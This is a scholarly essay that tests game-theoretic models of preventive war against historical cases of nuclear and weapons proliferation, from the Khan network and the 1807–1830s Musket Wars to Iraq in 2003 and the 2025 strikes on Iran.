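Iran bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts from the network in 1987, and more parts and a better design in the mid-1990s. Libya ordered much more, starting in 1997. It received complete centrifuges, parts for many more, uranium ready for enrichment and a bomb design, which appears to have been the one China had given Pakistan. It also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of the more advanced type. North Korea got about two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoirs of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the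 time.

The network was hard to detect because it split the work between countries. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and traders in Dubai forwarded them under false descriptions. International inspectors had an early warning in 1995, when they found an Iraqi memo about a bomb design that had been offered to Iraq in Khan's name in 1990. Iraq had suspected a trap, and the inspectors could not establish who was behind the offer. They first entered Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in February 2003, nearly 16 years after the first sale, and only after an exile group had revealed the site.

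American and British intelligence had penetrated the network years earlier but kept watching to learn more. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya, which had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March, renounced its programme in December. It then gave up its equipment and documents, including the bomb design. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

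A shared supplier speeds up several programmes but also exposes them to the same leak. Suppose each of three customers has an independent 10% chance per year of revealing the network. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 27%, and the others may then lose their secrecy too. Buying from a network may therefore be a poor choice for a slow programme, which has to stay hidden for longer.

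Libya's programme was slow. When Libya gave it up, it had run only a few small groups of centrifuges, and much of its equipment was still in crates. Iran took about 20 years from its first purchase to enriching uranium in any quantity. North Korea's 2006 test used plutonium from its own reactor, so Pakistan's help probably contributed little to it, although Kroenig mentions the test soon after describing that help. These three cases support Montgomery's argument better than they support an eightfold increase in risk. But the help mattered later. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges, which it had built inside a nuclear complex that satellites had photographed for decades.

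It is unclear whether Khan's network fits Kroenig's theory of suppliers. Kroenig treats its transfers as Pakistan's, but Pakistan's government said Khan had acted without its approval. If Khan mainly wanted money, the economic motive that Kroenig rejects for states may matter for individuals who control a state's technology. Gheorghe's market also differs from Khan's because she counts exporting governments, not smugglers. She considers the black market much weaker than the legal one, though it helped both Pakistan and North Korea.

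### When buyers become suppliers

Much of the spread of nuclear weapons has followed a chain in which the Soviet Union helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan's technology went to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2004 Chaim Braun and Christopher Chyba argued that such buyers could supply one another, forming what they called proliferation rings. One state might trade its missiles for another's centrifuges, for example, and neither would need to buy from the advanced countries that export controls cover.

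If outside help speeds up weapons programmes, an attack or agreement that stops one programme also lowers λ, the chance of success per period, for that state's future customers. Two-state models leave out this benefit. Suppose B's programme has a 5% chance of success per period, which is just low enough for A to tolerate. If B's success would also speed up another hostile state's programme, A expects to lose more by waiting and may attack. B would then be safer if it could credibly promise not to export, but this promise has the same commitment problem as a promise not to use the weapon for bargaining.

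Montgomery replied in 2005 that the buyers were less advanced than this argument implied, because they lacked tacit knowledge. He recommended targeting the hubs of the networks. The collapse of Khan's business after 2003 suggests that this can work, but by then North Korea had begun to supply a reactor to Syria.

### Syria's reactor

In April 2008 American intelligence officials said that North Korea had helped Syria build a nuclear reactor near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, in a building that Israeli aircraft destroyed on 6 September 2007. They said the reactor was the same type as North Korea's at Yongbyon, which is suited to making plutonium. Work started in about 2001. Syria put up a false roof and walls to hide the reactor's distinctive shape, and kept visible defences away from the site. Satellites photographed the building, but the Americans recognised it as a reactor only in the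 spring of 2007, when Israel showed them photographs taken inside.

Syria's nuclear project stayed hidden for about six years, and Israel attacked about six months after identifying it. Foreign help made the secrecy easier. Syria had no large nuclear industry whose growth might have attracted attention, and it copied a proven design instead of running its own experiments. The help also left evidence. One photograph showed a senior North Korean nuclear official with his Syrian counterpart.

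The threshold rule does not explain the timing. The officials thought the reactor was nearly ready but had found no reprocessing plant, without which Syria could not extract plutonium. The chance of a Syrian bomb within a year was close to zero, so under the rule A should have waited. But bombing a reactor that has been running may spread radioactive material, and Israeli leaders wanted to act before the reactor started.

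A small change to Bas and Coe's model shows why losing the chance to attack later can matter more than the immediate risk. Suppose there is no risk this period but a 10% risk in every later one. With war costs of 0.05 each and δ = 0.95, an attack now is worth 15 to A. If an attack will be just as feasible next period, waiting is worth 15.25, so A waits. But if this period is A's last chance to attack, waiting is worth at most 14.4, so A attacks now. Late discovery makes such an attack more likely because it leaves A less time before the deadline.

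The United States saw the same evidence and declined to bomb the site. President Bush's intelligence advisers were confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they knew of no reprocessing plant. Israel had more to lose from a Syrian bomb, so a smaller probability was enough to justify an attack. Israel also stayed silent afterwards, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. International inspectors concluded in 2011 that it very likely had been one.

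Kroenig's 2009 article lists Syria among countries that had received no sensitive assistance, because his definition excludes reactors. His data also stop in 2000. A study that used them to test whether foreign help provokes attacks would therefore miss Syria, where the help was decisive and the attack came in peacetime. Syria had one site and one known supplier. There is no public evidence that it built a second reactor, though Gheorghe's argument about replacing bombed plants would lead one to fear that it would.

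## Historical cases of weapons known to be spreading

In the four cases below, both sides knew beforehand that a weapon was spreading, as the bargaining models assume. Bas and Coe use three of them to illustrate their 2012 model. The fourth, the American debate over China's first bomb, is a useful check on the model because they did not choose it.

| Case | State A and state B | Shift in power, as A saw it | When A expected B to get the weapon | Cost of attacking | Outcome |
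|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musket Wars | Tribes with and without muskets | Large | Probably soon | Low | A attacked |
| 1945–49 | United States, Soviet Union | Large | About 1953 | High | No attack |
| 1960–64 | United States, China | Disputed | 1964 or 1965 | High without Soviet help | No attack |
| 1967 | Egypt, Israel | Large, if Egypt thought it could win | Before Egypt | Uncertain | B attacked first |

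### The Musket Wars

Between 1818 and the early 1830s, Maori tribes fought a series of wars that killed thousands of people in a population of perhaps 100,000. Ngapuhi, a northern people, lived around the harbour that most European ships visited. This gave them a near monopoly on the firearms trade, according to *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022). *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) cites European estimates that Ngapuhi had about 500 muskets in 1820 and between 1,000 and 2,000 a year later. Their leader, Hongi Hika, brought back 300 of these from a journey to England and Sydney, and then led large armies south.

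Bas and Coe argue that these attacks were preventive. The northern tribes knew that Europeans would look for other places to trade, so the tribes' advantage would not last. Attacking was easy because muskets killed from a distance and potatoes, another European import, could feed a long expedition.

Suppose muskets gave A a 90% chance of beating a tribe without them and a 50% chance against a tribe that had them. With war costs of 0.05 each and δ = 0.95, A should attack if B's chance of getting muskets is above 2.6% per year. The real chance was almost certainly higher, so the model can easily explain the wars. But Bas and Coe quote no Maori leader who gave this reason for fighting.

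The historian Angela Ballara (1990), in *Hongi Hika*, emphasises revenge. In 1807 or 1808 another tribe, Ngati Whatua, ambushed a Ngapuhi force that had some muskets and killed two of Hongi's brothers. Ballara writes that this obliged Hongi to avenge the defeat, and that he pursued traditional goals with new weapons. He did not try to occupy the land of the tribes he defeated. This fits poorly with the preventive explanation, because survivors who kept their land could later trade its produce for muskets.

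Hongi did take captives, however, about 2,000 in 1818 and another 2,000 in 1821, according to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*. The captives grew potatoes and prepared flax, which Ngapuhi exchanged for more guns. Around 1820 a musket could cost 200 baskets of potatoes, so taking a rival's workers also made it harder for the rival to arm. Bentley thinks the purpose was to get labour for buying guns, which suggests that A may attack because it can use what it wins to buy weapons, a motive the bargaining models leave out.

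In her later book *Taua*, Ballara argues that most of these wars would have happened without muskets, although she accepts that muskets had "an accelerating effect". Rawiri Taonui, who reviewed the book in *New Zealand Books*, thought she might have underrated the advantage muskets gave a tribe whose opponent had none.

Revenge and a temporary advantage are compatible motives, since a leader who wants revenge has reason to take it before his enemy is armed. Hongi's choice of targets offers a little evidence about which mattered more. His first opponents in 1821, Ngati Paoa, had traded with European ships since 1794 and had about 100 muskets, so they were a plausible future threat. But in 1823 he attacked Te Arawa, an inland people who reportedly had one musket. Opportunity or an old quarrel seems to explain that attack better than fear of their future strength.

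If the aim was to keep muskets from spreading, the wars failed. They started an arms race, and Hepburn-Roper's shipping records show that traders exported more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand in the 1830s. NZHistory's *End of the wars* reports that once most tribes were heavily armed, quick victories no longer seemed possible and tribes looked for ways to make peace. This fits Bas and Coe's model, which predicts peace when both sides have the weapon. But tribes that had fought only because they expected easy victories would also have stopped once their rivals were heavily armed, and exhaustion and missionary influence also helped to end the fighting.

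### The end of the American monopoly

In a private note of June 1946, President Truman proposed building up a stock of atomic bombs and wrote "drop one on Stalin". Historians have found that senior officials seriously considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The officials expected a Soviet bomb to remove a major American advantage, expose the weakness of Western armies in Europe and put American cities at risk of surprise attack. Yet the United States did not attack before the first Soviet test in August 1949.

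One explanation for why the United States did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union is that the losses would have been too great. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe. The Americans had too few bombs and aircraft to cover the targets, and too little intelligence to strike only the nuclear sites. Marc Trachtenberg, among others, takes this view.

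George Quester and Scott Silverstone object that the United States had chosen to be unprepared. It rebuilt its forces in about two years after the Korean War began in 1950, and could have started doing so in 1946. They argue that moral restraint kept it from attacking. An unprovoked attack would probably have killed millions of civilians, and officials did not believe the public would support it.

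The third explanation, suggested by Bas and Coe, is that Washington was waiting until a Soviet bomb seemed closer. American intelligence thought 1953 the most likely date, with a small chance of 1951 or 1952, so there was no need to pay for the necessary forces in 1946. This would explain the lack of preparation without assuming that Washington had ruled out war.

These explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose American leaders put the risk of a Soviet bomb at 1% per year until 1950, 5% in 1951 and 10% in 1952. With the 6.6% threshold from the earlier example, they would plan to attack at the start of 1952. If they needed two years to rearm, they would start rearming at the beginning of 1950. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, before rearmament could have distinguished a government with this plan from one that never intended to attack.

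Planning documents might still show why Washington did not attack. If it was waiting to attack later, the papers should show officials tying a timetable for rearmament to the estimated date of the Soviet bomb, and bringing it forward whenever that date moved closer. If the expected losses deterred them, officials should have rejected an attack even in papers that assumed the bomb was close. If they held back for moral reasons, the papers should show them objecting in private even to a war they expected to win with few losses.

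Bas and Coe cite no such timetable, but they cite the historian Michael Gordin, who writes that the distant date discouraged an attack. He gives more weight to the military's doubts that it had enough troops, planes and bombs. The rearmament that followed the Soviet test is only weak support for Bas and Coe, since the Korean War was also a reason to rearm. On this evidence, the expected date probably contributed to American restraint, but doubts about military strength seem to have mattered more.

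Stolen information sped up the Soviet programme and made an early bomb more likely, but American officials did not raise their estimate of that chance because they did not know how much the spies had learned. Some analysts also believed, wrongly, that the United States had cornered the supply of nuclear material. According to The American Spectator's *No Monopoly on Mass Destruction*, General Groves based his forecast that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years on exclusive contracts with uranium suppliers, while scientists from the bomb project expected one much sooner.

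Bas and Coe argue that spying also gave Moscow a reason to keep its progress secret. The Americans would think the Soviet bomb was further off than it was, either because they had not noticed the spies or because they had noticed, fed them false information and expected it to slow the work.

The model predicts that B will make concessions until it has the weapon. Bas and Coe see this pattern in Soviet behaviour, which they describe as careful before 1949 and bolder afterwards, when Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South. But the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, during the American monopoly, which does not look like the conduct of a state trying to buy off an attack.

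### American plans against China's bomb

By the summer of 1963, American intelligence thought China might test a bomb within a year or two, which was too soon for timing to explain why the United States did not attack. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, said Kennedy used to wonder aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities.

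McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed the discussions of attacking China's nuclear program as mere talk. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to show that officials had gone further and started contingency planning for air attacks. After talks in 1963 with Chiang Ching-kuo, a Taiwanese general, the CIA and the Pentagon became more interested in covert action, including a commando raid from Taiwan. Historians still disagree about Kennedy's intentions. Lawrence Freedman argues that the president had no specific action in mind and was not really pressing for a strike.

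Officials also disagreed about how much a Chinese bomb would matter. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, predicted a "marked impact" on American security. In a report that year, the State Department predicted mainly political and psychological effects, as Asian governments became more willing to accommodate China. According to an intelligence estimate of July 1963, China would not take much greater military risks but would probably become more assertive. The acting head of the State Department's intelligence bureau pointed out in a footnote that these conclusions seemed contradictory.

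By late 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. According to the State Department study quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the military problems would stay much the same, mainly probing operations, small border wars and Chinese support for revolutions. If Johnson was right, the shift in power was probably smaller than the cost of war, in which case the model predicts no attack, however close China was to getting the bomb.

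If much of the harm from a Chinese bomb was psychological, the United States could reduce it without a war. In 1962 Secretary of State Dean Rusk approved a propaganda campaign that presented China's nuclear programme as late, hoping that Asians would react to a test by asking what had taken so long. He had rejected an earlier proposal to help India test a bomb first because he did not want to encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons.

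In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs examined ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban. Their options ranged from sabotage and a naval blockade to conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt military force unrealistic. China might retaliate, the war might spread, and China might not keep to a treaty it had been forced to sign. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

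The cost of an attack therefore depended on a third state, which the two-state models leave out. Bundy raised the Chinese programme with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, but the ambassador was not interested, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later rejected American approaches too. Foster mentioned an "accidental drop". Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) interprets this as a bombing disguised as an accident, possibly with Soviet agreement.

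The intelligence on timing was good, but partly by luck. In July 1963 analysts thought China's first test might come in early 1964, but more likely later that year or in 1965. China tested on 16 October 1964. The analysts had assumed the bomb would use plutonium, and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. Officials also thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was less than half the size needed to make weapons-grade uranium, when it was only months from producing enough for a bomb.

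A strike based on this intelligence could have come at the right time and still left the most important plant standing. In Bas and Coe's models, A may be unsure how far B's programme has advanced, but an attack always ends it, which American planners could not count on.

By late summer 1964, intelligence agencies had concluded that a test was coming soon. President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation, and Moscow was still unwilling to help. After the test, top officials no longer considered an attack workable unless China first committed a major act of aggression. The Diplomat's title probably overstates the State Department study's role by crediting it with preventing a war. Bundy remained attracted to the use of force after Robert Johnson reached his conclusion, and the election and Soviet refusal were separate reasons for restraint.

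In 1964 the United States did not attack China, a much weaker country, even though it expected a Chinese bomb very soon. This makes Bas and Coe's explanation of why it did not attack the Soviet Union before the 1949 test look less necessary. The case does not refute their explanation, because a Soviet bomb threatened a larger shift in power and might have justified heavier losses to prevent it.

### The Six-Day War

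In June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt and, within six days, defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Both Israel and Egypt had nuclear programmes. Neither had a bomb ready for use, but Israel was much further ahead. Bas and Coe argue that Egypt therefore had a strong reason to attack before Israel succeeded, since a bomb would make up for Israel's smaller population and territory.

The strength of this reason for attacking depends on how Egypt rated its army. Suppose Israel had a 20% chance per period of getting the bomb and Egypt had no chance, with war costs of 0.05 each and δ = 0.95. If Egypt thought it had a 50% chance of winning, and expected this to fall to 20% once Israel had the bomb, it should attack under the model. If it thought its chance was already 20% and would fall to 5%, it should not attack, because it had little left to lose. Egypt's rapid defeat suggests that its true chance was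 low, so the argument works best if Egyptian leaders were overconfident.

The war began with an Israeli attack, so Egypt's motive explains it only indirectly. Shlomo Aronson argues that Israel feared a strike on its nuclear programme and saw Egyptian troop movements into the Sinai as preparation for one. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez claim that the Soviet Union wanted to stop the Israeli programme, flew reconnaissance missions over its nuclear sites, and gave Egypt false reports of Israeli war preparations to worsen the crisis. Avner Cohen adds that Israel felt isolated because it feared losing American support if it pursued the bomb openly.

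On this account, Israel launched a preemptive attack because it expected a preventive one from Egypt. In Bas and Coe's model, Egypt has a reason to attack, but there is no advantage to striking first, so the model cannot explain why Israel attacked instead of waiting.

Bas and Coe acknowledge that many of these claims are controversial. They name Roland Popp, Guy Laron, and Yaacov Ro'i and Boris Morozov as historians with other views, and do not try to settle the dispute. The more familiar explanation, which requires no nuclear motive, starts with clashes on Israel's border with Syria. Egypt then moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which Israel had long said it would treat as a reason for war. Egyptian orders that made the reactor at Dimona a main target would support the nuclear explanation, but would not show that Israel attacked to protect the reactor.

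The dates are also uncertain. Kroenig's data put Israel's first bomb in 1967, so the war may have come at the very end of the period in which Egypt could have stopped Israel from building one.

After the war, Israel did not seriously consider attacking Egypt's nuclear programme. Bas and Coe attribute this to the programme's low chance of success, since Egypt had little money and had struggled to find a foreign supplier. Egypt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. They conclude that in this case the incentive to attack was greater before either state had the bomb than after one had it.

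### What chosen cases can test

Bas and Coe call their three cases illustrations and chose them to show different parts of the model. A war that fits the model is therefore weak evidence of how often the model is right. They say they want to use the 1967 case to explore the logic of one historical view.

Researchers can also fit the model to almost any outcome after the fact, because its threshold for attack is very sensitive to the cost of war, and historical documents rarely show precisely what cost a government had in mind. In a fairer test, one group of researchers would estimate the costs, the shift and the risk for each case without knowing the outcome, and the cases would include rivals who never came close to war.

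Even good records may not show what leaders believed. An intelligence estimate records the view of the analysts who wrote it, and a president may have ignored it or trusted someone else. In January 1963 Bundy told the head of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. Any planning that followed was still classified when Burr and Richelson wrote. The evidence for the Musket Wars is weaker still, because missionaries, traders and other visitors wrote most of the surviving accounts from the time. They counted muskets and described battles, but they were poorly placed to know how soon Hongi expected his enemies to be armed.

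## Historical cases where the programme itself was in doubt

Outsiders had to guess whether Iraq, Israel and Iran were each building a weapon at all, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, or already had one, as in Baliga and Sjöström's. In the Musket Wars and the case of China's first bomb, governments disagreed at most about when the weapon would arrive and how much it would matter.

### What the United States believed about Iraq

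In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to its *Key Judgments* (2002), Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The analysts thought Iraq would most likely have one between 2007 and 2009, but could have one within a year if it got weapons-grade material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it considered the evidence too weak to show that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

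An official who later defended the estimate, quoted by ProCon, said the agencies had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and moderate confidence that it did not yet have nuclear ones. But the analysts conceded that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. They blamed this on Iraqi concealment and assumed they were seeing only part of what existed.

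UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. They found missiles with a range about 30 kilometres over the UN's 150-kilometre limit. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

A few months of inspections might not change an attacker's mind, even if they find nothing. Suppose A is 90% sure that B has a programme, and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. If they find nothing, A should still be 82% sure. In Debs and Monteiro's example, A attacks if it is more than about 35% sure. To bring A's belief down that far, the inspectors would need a 94% chance of finding a real programme, and A won't believe they have that if it thinks B is an expert at hiding things.

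After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. According to PBS (2004), the group's head, Charles Duelfer, reported that Saddam Hussein "chose" not to have militarily significant amounts of such weapons between the two wars.

### The case that Saddam was bluffing

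Saddam may have had two motives for not doing more to prove that he had no weapons. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) describes a ruler who wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his arsenal afterwards. Drawing on interviews with Saddam in captivity, Duelfer added that Saddam had "purposely" left an ambiguous impression to deter Iran, according to remarks reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Senior Iraqis believed that missiles and chemical weapons had saved them in the war with Iran in the 1980s, so it would have been reasonable to want Iran to think they still had some.

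This would make Iraq a good example of the ambiguity models, especially Hummel's version with two adversaries. Iran might attack if Iraq looked weak, and the United States might attack if Iraq looked armed. In the earlier example of a greedy and a fearful power, doubt stops protecting B if the fearful power becomes much less tolerant of risk. American tolerance for risk probably fell after the attacks of September 2001, so a bluff that was sensible in the 1990s could have become fatal by 2002.

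Baliga and Sjöström's model can also explain Iraq's decision to readmit inspectors as a response to the American threat, which had become more urgent than the Iranian one. But inspectors in the model can always tell whether the state they inspect is armed, so readmitting them should have ended the doubt about Iraq's weapons.

### The case that Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues instead that Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal when continued denial kept sanctions in place but further admissions also made them less likely to end. Officials who did not carry out orders made the problem worse.

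Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a lecture based on Iraqi records and the private papers of officials and inspectors, traces the dilemma to spring 1991. The ceasefire after the Gulf War required Iraq to disarm completely and verifiably. Iraq's weapons scientists advised declaring everything, but Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, decided to declare only what outsiders already knew. Inspectors soon photographed trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme.

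Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons that the inspectors had not found. It destroyed them in secret because officials feared that admitting to them would provoke an attack. This removed most of the threat, but Iraq could not prove that the weapons were gone, because the inspectors wanted to account for every rocket and warhead and nobody could count those already destroyed.

Later admissions caused trouble for the same reason. By 1995 the inspectors had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Kamel warned that a full confession would reopen every other file, because Iraq had disguised biological work in its chemical declarations. Iraq decided to admit making large amounts of biological agents but deny putting them into weapons, a denial nobody was likely to believe. Kamel then defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over its hidden documents before he could reveal their contents.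 Sceptical governments took the handover as proof that Iraq was always hiding something.

Saddam could not fully control his officials either. Ministers spent hours pleading with staff to cooperate with the inspectors. Some employees hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or expecting the government to fall. In late 2002 officials ordered staff never to mention nerve gas in any communication, so that nobody could cite a stray remark as a violation. Outsiders saw such precautions as a cover-up.

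In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Pauly (2025) agrees with much of this but thinks Braut-Hegghammer puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He argues that Iraq had little reason to cooperate because the United States could not credibly promise to reward it. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam concluded that he would face sanctions with or without inspectors.

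### Weighing the two explanations

Each explanation can account for much of the same evidence.

| What happened | If Iraq was bluffing | If Iraq could not prove its innocence |
|---|---|---|
| It destroyed weapons in secret | This kept Iran guessing | It feared punishment for having had them |
| It obstructed inspectors in the 1990s | This preserved doubt | It was protecting its security services and hiding past crimes |
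| Senior officers were unsure whether it had weapons | Saddam let few people know | They did not believe his denials |
| It readmitted inspectors in 2002 | The United States had become the greater danger | It was trying again to comply |

RFE/RL reported that Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons (third row), alongside Duelfer's account of deliberate ambiguity. But Braut-Hegghammer found that even senior officials doubted Saddam when he told them there were no weapons, so the officers' uncertainty is weak evidence that he was bluffing.

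The internal records support the second explanation. Early in 2002 Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. In their correspondence they gave several reasons for not doing so, including treaty obligations, the identities of former suppliers and military details about missiles. Braut-Hegghammer does not report any wish to keep Iran guessing. Pauly also finds no new evidence for the bluff. In a 1998 meeting Saddam told his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

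The evidence for a bluff comes largely from what Saddam told his captors, and he may have preferred to describe a clever strategy rather than a failure. The idea also predated 2004. UN inspectors had suggested privately in 1992 that Iraq was afraid of looking weak to Iran, and Braut-Hegghammer points out that some of them took part in the investigation after the invasion. Still, Saddam may have had a motive that he did not discuss in recorded meetings, and he could have valued Iran's uncertainty without making it his main aim. Concern about Iran probably contributed to his caution in the early 1990s but explains less about his behaviour in 2002 and 2003.

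If this is right, Iraq is a poor example of deterrence by doubt. The outcome fits Debs and Monteiro's model better, since the United States started a mistaken preventive war without conclusive evidence. But in their model B may use A's poor intelligence to arm, whereas by 2002 Iraq wanted to remove the uncertainty and could not. The model by Jelnov and colleagues comes closer because it includes an innocent state that refuses inspections, but that state could prove its innocence by opening its sites. None of these models covers a B that has destroyed its own evidence, or whose confessions make A more suspicious.

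The inspectors' findings may also have hardly mattered. Pauly cites an official who gathered in July 2002 that President Bush had already decided on war. In March 2003 Bush said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. That would make the United States a hawk in Baliga and Sjöström's sense, a player that attacks whatever it learns about B's weapons. In early 2003 Iraqi officials made proposals that the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, thought could have resolved the main open questions within months, but nobody can know whether a favourable answer would have stopped the invasion.

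### How Israel's silence arose

Israel had a secret weapons programme, which it neither confirmed nor denied. This policy developed mainly through dealings with the United States, not with its enemies. American officials identified the French-built reactor at Dimona in 1960, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that it was for peaceful purposes. President Kennedy pressed for inspections, and American scientists visited the site several times between 1961 and 1969. Israel controlled what they saw, and they did not find the underground plant for extracting plutonium.

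In 1963 Kennedy asked Shimon Peres, a senior defence official, about Israel's intentions. Peres answered that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region, which became the official formula. By 1968 Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, was arguing that a weapon did not count as "introduced" if nobody had tested or announced it.

President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding in September 1969. As Avner Cohen and other historians have reconstructed it, Israel would neither test nor declare a weapon, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American visits to Dimona ended. No full record of the two leaders' private conversation is public, so the exact terms are uncertain.

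The arrangement let the United States keep opposing the spread of nuclear weapons without punishing a friend, and it let Israel keep its weapons without a public confrontation. Silence may also have reduced the pressure on Arab governments to build their own bombs, though Iraq and Libya tried.

### Why nobody destroyed Israel's programme

The United States was best able to stop Israel's programme but had little reason to use force. An Israeli bomb would encourage other countries to arm and complicate relations with the Arab states and the Soviet Union, but it would barely weaken the United States in a war. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the cost of an attack was larger than the coming shift in power.

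Egypt had much more to lose, and in 1966 President Nasser publicly threatened a preventive war if Israel made nuclear weapons. But Egypt could not count on winning one. Israel defeated it the following year, at about the time that Israel completed its first bomb. Secrecy about the completion date probably also made it harder for Egypt to decide when it had to act. The period before 1967 therefore fits the hidden-programme models reasonably well, provided that Egypt's weakness is part of the explanation.

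Baliga and Sjöström's model fits the years after 1967 less well, because it requires doubt about whether Israel had nuclear weapons, and that doubt shrank even though Israel stayed silent. American newspapers reported in 1970 that the US government believed Israel could make nuclear weapons. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the site to a British newspaper. Israel got most of the deterrence that an open arsenal would have provided while avoiding much of the diplomatic backlash.

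The weapons did not prevent every attack either. Egypt and Syria went to war in 1973 to recover land they had lost in 1967, presumably judging that Israel would not use nuclear weapons against an attack with such limited aims. That nobody attacked Dimona in those years is only weak evidence that doubt about Israel's weapons deterred its enemies, because a preventive strike would have come too late once Israel had usable bombs.

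### What was in doubt about Iran

By 2025 outsiders knew much more about Iran's uranium than about what Iran meant to do with it. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran had limited its enrichment to 3.67% in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the limits. The IAEA estimated that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew from about 275 kg in February 2025 to 409 kg in mid-May and 440.9 kg by 13 June, the day Israel attacked.

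By the International Atomic Energy Agency's yardstick, about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is enough for one bomb if a state enriches it further, to around 90%. Iran had enough for about ten bombs. Most of the enrichment work was already done, but Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into metal, build a working device and fit it to a missile.

Published intelligence judgments differed partly because they concerned different steps toward a bomb. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he had suspended in 2003. In May the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could probably enrich enough uranium for a first bomb in less than a week. In June American officials told reporters that Iran was up to three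 years away from a weapon it could deliver to a target. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months, and Israel said it had intelligence of secret work on weapon components.

Khamenei had repeatedly denied that Iran was building a bomb, as CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026) notes. But in 2024 one of his advisers, Kamal Kharrazi, said Iran would change its doctrine if its existence came under threat. This stance, which did not prevent the attack, was closer to Fuhrmann's latent deterrence than to deterrence by doubt, because Iran displayed its ability to build a weapon without suggesting that it already had one.

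If the American judgment that Iran was not building a weapon was right, the June 2025 strikes were mistaken in Debs and Monteiro's sense. They were probably not mistaken in Bas and Coe's sense, because Iran had nearly completed the first stage, making the material for a weapon. Bas and Coe's model assumes that a state in this position goes on to build the weapon as fast as it can. Iran appeared to have stopped just before that step, perhaps to keep the option while avoiding an attack. If so, its chance of getting a bomb in a given year depended more on a political decision than on technical progress, and intelligence agencies find political decisions much harder to forecast.

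### Whether the attackers waited until success looked near

At first sight, the timing fits Bas and Coe's prediction that attackers wait until B is close to success. Iran had more highly enriched uranium than ever before, and the stock had grown by 60% in four months.

But by Bas and Coe's four-year standard, Iran had arguably been nearing success for about 18 years before the strikes. According to a 2007 American estimate, it could have enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb at some point between 2010 and 2015. One attack in 18 years is close to the 6% annual rate in Bas and Coe's data. Because Iran had been near success for so long, its nearness does little to explain why the attack came in 2025.

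The cost of attacking had fallen more recently. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had relied on to retaliate, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence. In Bas and Coe's basic example, A tolerates a 15% risk per period if war costs each side 0.12 but attacks if it costs 0.05, so the fall in cost alone could have led Israel to attack a programme it would otherwise have tolerated.

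Israel's opportunity to attack might also not have lasted, because Iran could rebuild its defences and move equipment deeper underground. Israel therefore had some of the same reason to act early as it had with the Syrian reactor in 2007. Shortly before the strikes, Iran's uranium stock grew and attacking became easier, and one case is not enough to tell which mattered more.

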